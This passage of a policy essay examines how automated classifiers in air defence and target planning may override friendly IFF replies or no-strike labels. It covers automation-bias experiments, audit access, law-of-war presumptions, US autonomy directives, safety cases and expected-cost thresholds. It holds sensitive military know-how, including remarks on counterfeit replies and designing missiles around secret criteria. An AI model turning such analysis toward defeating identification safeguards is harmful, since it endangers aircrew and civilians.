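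Bryant's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Other studies have found conflicting results on whether telling people how likely an aid is to be right helps them use it better. The Canadian team also planned a field test but had to abandon it. The one exercise they explored was Bold Quest Plus, held in Florida in July 2008. The forward air controllers there were key to the identification decisions, but they were helping to run the exercise and produced no data.

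A related experiment suggests that warnings can bias crews too. Twenty-eight Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, sometimes after reading a general threat warning. The warning made them report more hostile contacts but did not make them significantly better at finding real ones, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies. If a missile alert has the same effect, crews will be least likely to question wrong "hostile" labels when those errors are most common.

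In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

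People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. In the AI condition, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The description of the algorithm's testing mattered mostly to people who already trusted AI, and less to those who distrusted it.

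Changing an answer to follow advice isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice, so the experiment measures willingness to follow advice better than it measures automation bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the AI's advice, they report these results:

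| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are easy to misread because the number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, and that advice was wrong in only about half of them. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets followed it in 8 per cent of their answers and the public in 18 per cent.

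The last row is more misleading. If the advice was correct in about half of the trials, 44 per cent of all trials is nearly 90 per cent of the trials with correct advice. Many of those cadets must already have given the correct answer, so they had nothing to change. The table therefore can't support the researchers' conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice.

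The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice seems more reliable, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs. Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whether it was human or AI.

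These results probably understate the problem for a crew in service. The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently very accurate, as a good classifier would be. The experiments also did not measure errors of omission. Participants always saw the advice and decided whether to accept it, but an operator may never learn that the software has discarded a friendly reply.

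### Showing the conflict

An operator who sees only the word "missile" has no particular reason to doubt it. If the screen also shows "valid friendly reply rejected 3 seconds ago", the operator has a reason to doubt the classification and can send another query, ask a neighbouring unit or hold fire. Patriot crews now learn to question the system's classifications, but a crew has to become suspicious before it does so.

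The third Canadian experiment offers some indirect support. People relied on the device more appropriately when the identification signal included the device's reliability than when the reliability appeared separately. They were also better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as the device's reliability fell. An air-defence display could similarly fade a "missile" symbol when the evidence conflicts, instead of putting the warning in a separate window. But the experiment used a rifle aid, and it tested reliability information, not conflicts between sources.

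Commanders may object that this slows urgent decisions. If reading the line and thinking about it takes five seconds, a missile travelling at 600 metres a second gets 3 kilometres closer. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so it could have spared five seconds. A crew facing a ballistic missile with only a few seconds left might not be able to, but it couldn't usefully review the label in that time anyway. Such cases need limits on what the classifier may override by itself, because a nominal human check would only make it look as if someone had reviewed the label.

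Time pressure is another reason to show the conflict. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined shorter times with more hidden features. The effect of time alone is therefore unknown. If hurried people rely more on advice, they especially need to know when it is doubtful.

A stronger objection is that crews will stop reading the warnings. In Military Times in March 2026, Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, recalled the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often stopped with an unexplained error message, and operators pressed P to continue so often that they kept doing it when the fault was real. The machine gave six overdoses, three of them fatal.

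At 19 overrides a day, a crew would see a conflict about every 75 minutes, which seems bearable. If the screen also flagged every small disagreement about an aircraft's type, the crew might see hundreds a day. The display should interrupt them only when resolving a conflict could change whether they fire, and it should show what disagrees with what. Other disagreements can go in the log.

No public experiment seems to have compared the two displays for overrides of friendly replies, though one would not be difficult to run. Crews could work through the same recorded tracks with each display while testers recorded wrong engagements, missed attackers and time taken. The recordings should contain few wrong overrides, as in real service, or the crews will be unrealistically alert.

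### What outsiders can obtain

Even a perfect log is of little use to auditors who can't see it. In the four best-known recent cases, most of the missing information is the kind an audit of overrides needs.

| Case | What is public | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A summary of the RAF board's findings | The missile criteria and the order of events in the software |
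| F/A-18, 2003 | A short summary; the full Defense Science Board report is classified | The IFF history and the radar data behind the missile track |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | A 152-page report with many conclusions blacked out | Whether the replies reached the ship, and who or what changed the labels |
| Minab, 2026 | Press accounts; the Pentagon inquiry is unpublished | What Maven displayed to the staff who reviewed the target |

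Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew the missile criteria could design a missile that doesn't meet them. But the same secrecy keeps outsiders from discovering that the criteria are too broad, so an independent reviewer with security clearance has to examine them.

Several official bodies can see more than the public can. By law, the director of the Pentagon's operational test office has access to any department record the director considers necessary, but the office mostly examines tests, so it may never see the log of a wartime override. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate operations, but the defence secretary can block an inquiry that requires sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and must then explain the decision to Congress. Congressional committees can demand classified reports and hold closed hearings. Replaying a case takes a working copy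 of the software and people who can run it, so the committees would probably need outside help.

Accident boards usually have the best access to the evidence. US military safety investigators can promise confidentiality to witnesses and manufacturers so that they speak frankly. This helps the investigators find the cause, but it keeps some of what they learn from other inquiries. A foreign board has even less access, as the RAF board did with Patriot's software.

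An auditor's access also depends on the contract. If the manufacturer owns the logs or the only copy of an old software version, it can refuse an auditor on commercial grounds. Before signing, the buyer has to secure access to both and the right to show them to an outside body.

The offices that could use this access have lost staff. Hegseth's May 2025 order cut the operational test office from 94 staff to 46. The civilian-harm teams at the Pentagon and Central Command had shrunk even more sharply by the time of the Minab strike. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others across the government. These offices' legal powers are largely intact, but an office with half the staff will examine fewer systems or examine them less closely.

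A cleared auditor could publish useful figures without revealing any threshold, such as how many overrides a classifier made in each direction, how many the auditor checked, and how many of those checked were harmful or undetermined. These figures could help an enemy work out whether counterfeit replies are working, so the auditor might publish them a year late and combine figures from several units.

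## How much evidence an override should need

Even if auditors published the number of harmful overrides, someone would still have to decide how many are too many, which involves two decisions. Long before operations, a buyer or commander decides whether the classifier is good enough to override identifications at all. During operations, a crew or program determines whether the evidence about a particular object justifies rejecting the identity that a sensor or database has given it.

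A score of 97 per cent for "missile" means little unless the classifier's scores are calibrated, and a crew can't check the calibration during an attack.

### Verification and doubt in the law of war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on individual attacks. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances. A planner with three days can get a new satellite picture, but a missile crew with eight seconds can at most send another IFF query. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, so they must still consider a warning that arrives after approval.

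Articles 50 and 52 cover the doubt that remains. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. An object that normally has a civilian purpose, such as a school or a house, counts as civilian if there is real doubt about whether it is in military use. Neither article says how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule for people applies only to substantial doubt and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

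Under these rules, software needs more evidence to change "school" to "barracks" than to make the opposite change. It has to overcome a presumption that the school is civilian, but it only has to raise a doubt about whether the barracks is military. The presumption helps only if planners have a doubt, and they have no reason to if the software overwrites "school" with "barracks" and shows them only the new label.

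The protocol gives less protection in the air. Its detailed rules mainly cover attacks that affect civilians on land. For air combat, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which is slightly less demanding, according to the Red Cross's commentary. The rules on doubt also don't protect a friendly fighter from its own side, because its crew are not civilians, so that protection has to come from the rules of engagement.

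The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual used to say that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision instead tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is closer to the protocol, but "indicates" could describe quite weak evidence, such as a ten-year-old database entry listing a site as a "naval facility".

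### Positive identification and target vetting

US rules of engagement often require "positive identification" before an attack. The card that American troops carried in the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined it as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. Troops who lacked it were to contact their next higher commander.

Reasonable certainty has no agreed percentage. Suppose one unit takes it to mean 80 per cent and another 95 per cent, and each attacks 1,000 targets that only just qualify. The first unit will hit 200 wrong targets and the second 50.

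In air-defence doctrine, "positive identification" means identifying an object by observing it, for example by sight, radar signature or IFF, rather than inferring its identity from its route or location. A log entry with that phrase could therefore mean that someone was sure, or only that a sensor had measured something.

For strikes planned in advance, US doctrine separates vetting, which checks whether the intelligence about a target is accurate, from validation, which checks whether attacking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. Validation can't make up for missing vetting, because a lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval base is a lawful target without checking that the building is a naval base.

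Vetting is optional, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the Iran war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting. A sensible minimum would be to require vetting whenever software has changed a target's label to one that makes engagement more likely.

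According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has made only the 2018 edition public, so outsiders can't check the current wording. The new text envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

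### Approving the system

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons before adopting them, and the United States does so under its own policy. Reviewers determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances, for instance because nobody can aim it at a specific target. A missile battery could pass this review whether its classifier wrongly overrode 1 in 100 friendly replies or 1 in 10,000.

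*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and testing that provides "sufficient confidence" in the system. It sets no numerical threshold for either.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help programmes through this review, but imposed no major new limits. Officials can waive the review for urgent military need. According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had been required to undergo the review in the seven years since the directive first appeared.

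Neither a missile battery nor target-planning software is likely to face this senior review. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend manned sites against very fast or very large attacks, which probably covers Patriot. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which may include planning software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system itself. That would close the second gap but require many more reviews.

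The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a yearly review after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text seems to be public. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the latest version, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about how it reviews particular weapons under the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

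The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It sets no error rate that an official could use to judge which barriers are necessary. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis.

A Senate committee has proposed putting the existing review into law. Its draft defence bill would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply the evidence missing from Patriot's record. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems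 work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon has asked this year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Under a Pentagon memo meant to speed approval of counter-drone weapons, officials are to treat delay as an operational risk and generally complete legal reviews within ten days, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a November reissue of what is probably the same memo. Delay is a risk because a base without an approved system can't stop a drone.

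The memo also says the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is reasonable if a retrained model, a new prior or a new library of drone signatures counts as a material change. If officials consider only hardware changes, a classifier could keep its old approval despite quite different override behaviour.

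### Assurance levels and safety cases

Civil aviation matches the effort spent checking software to the worst harm a failure could cause. Its software standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft to E for software that can't affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26. Militaries could grade override functions in the same way. Software that can replace a valid friendly reply with a missile symbol would be at the top level, and software that can only change one type of enemy bomber to another would be much lower.

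Aviation rules also generally require that catastrophic failures of an aircraft system happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Regulators therefore rely heavily on how carefully engineers designed and checked the system. This has worked very well overall, but it did not expose the two-spike flaw in the A330.

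The method also fits neural networks badly. Level A tests must exercise every statement and decision in the code. A neural network runs nearly the same code on every picture, so a single picture can exercise nearly all of it without revealing anything about what the network has learned.

A safety case is more flexible because developers choose the evidence to suit the system and have to explain why it is enough. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning. Developers first set safety requirements for the model. They then argue that the training data, the trained model and the test results meet those requirements, and that the argument still holds once the model is part of a larger system.

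Suppose IFF replies carry a code that changes with time. The developers of a battery's classifier want it to discard replies with an old code, because an enemy may be playing back a recording. They might claim that, in the tested conditions, the classifier discards fewer than 1 in 10,000 genuine friendly replies.

| Argument | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only an old code can make the software discard a reply | A formal proof, and replays with different flight paths | A steeper dive changes the result |
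| Genuine replies almost never seem old | 30,000 independent genuine replies, none discarded | Even one of them discarded |
| The battery's clock is right | A check against an outside time signal every minute | The clock drifts in a test and the check still passes |
| Crews understand what "unknown" means after a discard | Exercises with a message saying why the reply was discarded | Crews fire at the track as if the software had confirmed a missile |

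The clock is the most likely weak point. All 30,000 replies may have come from batteries whose clocks were working, in which case they don't show what happens when a clock drifts. If the check can miss such a drift, the battery could discard every friendly reply for an hour, and another 30,000 successes with a working clock would not be evidence against this failure.

Developers should write down the defeating findings before testing. Otherwise, they will be tempted to explain away a bad result or collect only reassuring evidence. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. Developers could make the same assumption about a classifier with a long service record and few investigated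 overrides.

### One threshold or two

Once a classifier has passed its audit, it still needs a confidence threshold for overriding a particular identification. The right threshold differs greatly between two cases.

In the first case, a flight plan identifies a diving object as a returning friendly jet. After taking the flight plan into account, the classifier gives "missile" a score of 95 per cent. The battery has eight seconds left to fire. A missile that gets through would kill ten people on average, and the jet would have a crew of two.

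In the second case, planners are considering striking a building in three days. The database lists it as a school, but the classifier labels it "barracks" with 97 per cent confidence.

The argument for using one expected-cost rule in both directions is that people die whichever way the software errs. In the missile case, firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the probability of a missile is above 2/12, or about 17 per cent. If the 95 per cent score is right, 100 such tracks include 95 missiles and five jets. Firing at all of them would kill ten aircrew, while holding fire would let the missiles kill 950 people. A commander who required 99 per cent before any override toward engagement would lose those 950 people to save ten.

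The first reason for a stricter threshold is that the score may overstate the probability that a target is hostile. As in the earlier calibration example, a 95 per cent score can mean a true probability of only about 16 per cent if hostile objects are much rarer in service than in testing. Firing at 100 such tracks would then kill 168 aircrew, while holding fire would lead to 160 deaths. The break-even point also rises, from 17 to about 95 per cent, if the aircraft might be an airliner with 200 people aboard instead of a two-seat jet.

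A shot also can't be undone, whereas a crew that holds fire may get another look at the target. The RAF board thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Wrong shots can also disable the defence. After Patriot units shot down a second friendly aircraft, the Air Force stopped them from engaging without permission.

A stricter threshold can serve as a margin for what the classifier's calculation leaves out. Supporters of a single rule can rightly reply that, in principle, all of these factors belong in the calculation, but the classifier can't calculate the harm of losing the commanders' trust or detect that its scores no longer fit the mix of objects in the sky. In the missile case, though, the margin should be modest, because every missile the battery lets through can kill people too.

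In the building case, the cost rule goes wrong if it considers only two choices. Suppose hitting a school costs 100 units and leaving a barracks alone for the rest of the campaign costs 20. The strike then seems worthwhile at any probability above 83 per cent, and the classifier's 97 per cent passes easily. But the planners can also wait a day and get better evidence:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
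| Strike now | 3% × 100 = 3 |
| Never strike | 97% × 20 = 19.4 |
| Wait a day at a cost of 1, then decide correctly | 1 |

Waiting is the best choice, even if the check fails to recognise a school one time in ten, which would add 0.3 to the expected loss from waiting. The law leads to the same result, since checking is feasible and the building is listed as a school. A commander also may not legally attack a building that is probably civilian just because the expected loss from attacking is lower.

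Much of the disagreement over thresholds is therefore about what would be lost by checking again. In the building case, the loss is a day. If the missile crew had a minute instead of eight seconds, they would lose almost nothing by sending a second IFF query, and firing without one would be hard to justify whatever the classifier's score.

### Sources that software may not overrule

Some overrides may be dangerous enough to prohibit outright. Under such a ban, the classifier could report a conflict with a valid friendly reply or a no-strike entry, but only a person could change the target's identification.

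The best argument for a ban is that the software would need numbers nobody has. In the earlier example, an object had a missile-like flight path and a valid friendly reply. With one missile for every 4,000 friends, the probability that it was a missile was 0.13 per cent, so the cost rule would keep the friendly identity, just as a ban would.

They give different answers during a heavy raid. With one missile for every ten friends, the same evidence gives a probability of about 34 per cent that a track is a missile, which is above the 17 per cent threshold for firing. Holding fire on 100 such tracks would lead to 340 deaths, while firing would kill 132 aircrew. But if enemies counterfeit replies 0.1 per cent of the time, instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the probability falls to 5 per cent. Firing would then kill 190 aircrew to save 50 people. The right decision depends on the counterfeiting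 rate, which nobody can measure before the enemy starts counterfeiting replies.

Commanders could reduce the drawbacks of a ban by handling compromised codes across the whole force. If intelligence showed that an enemy had copied friendly replies, a commander could tell every battery to stop relying on that code until units had changed it. Someone who can warn the pilots would then make the decision, and would not have to make it within the eight seconds.

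For the building, a ban has little downside because people have time to decide. No-strike entries can go out of date, and an enemy may move into a protected site, but a reviewer can still remove the entry. Some protections also require steps that a label change can't replace. For example, a hospital that the enemy uses for attacks generally keeps its protection until the attacker has given a warning and the enemy has ignored it.

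A ban on overriding valid replies can still let the software reject replies from diving aircraft if it decides whether a reply is "valid" partly from the object's flight path. A position gate can also drop a reply before the ban applies. The ban should cover every way a reply can be lost after the receiver has decoded it, and testers should check that the friendly identity stays on the screen in each case.

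### Numbers and judgement

A standard of "reasonable certainty" lets a commander consider evidence that the software never receives, such as a radio message that a strike group is coming home early. A numerical threshold can make a poor estimate look precise. It can also lead staff to approve everything that scores 91 per cent because the threshold is 91. These are good reasons to let people refuse an override that meets the threshold.

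There is a case for stating the threshold as a number, because software that overrides automatically already has one, or something that acts like one, even if nobody has written it in the rules of engagement. Stating it lets testers measure how many harmful overrides it causes. It also lets commanders argue about the trade-offs before an attack, instead of leaving a programmer to choose a default.

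In the missile case, people have to make most of the judgements in advance. Commanders can set one threshold for a quiet night and another for a raid, and decide who may switch between them. During the last eight seconds, a crew can do little more than act on a clear conflict message. For the building, no score should be enough for an override without a reviewer who can order another check.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group argues that an operator with less time may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. Its proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems, so it would not cover the missile battery. It would not help with the building either, because planners there already have three days, and a five-second minimum would not guarantee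 enough time to check when someone last photographed a school.
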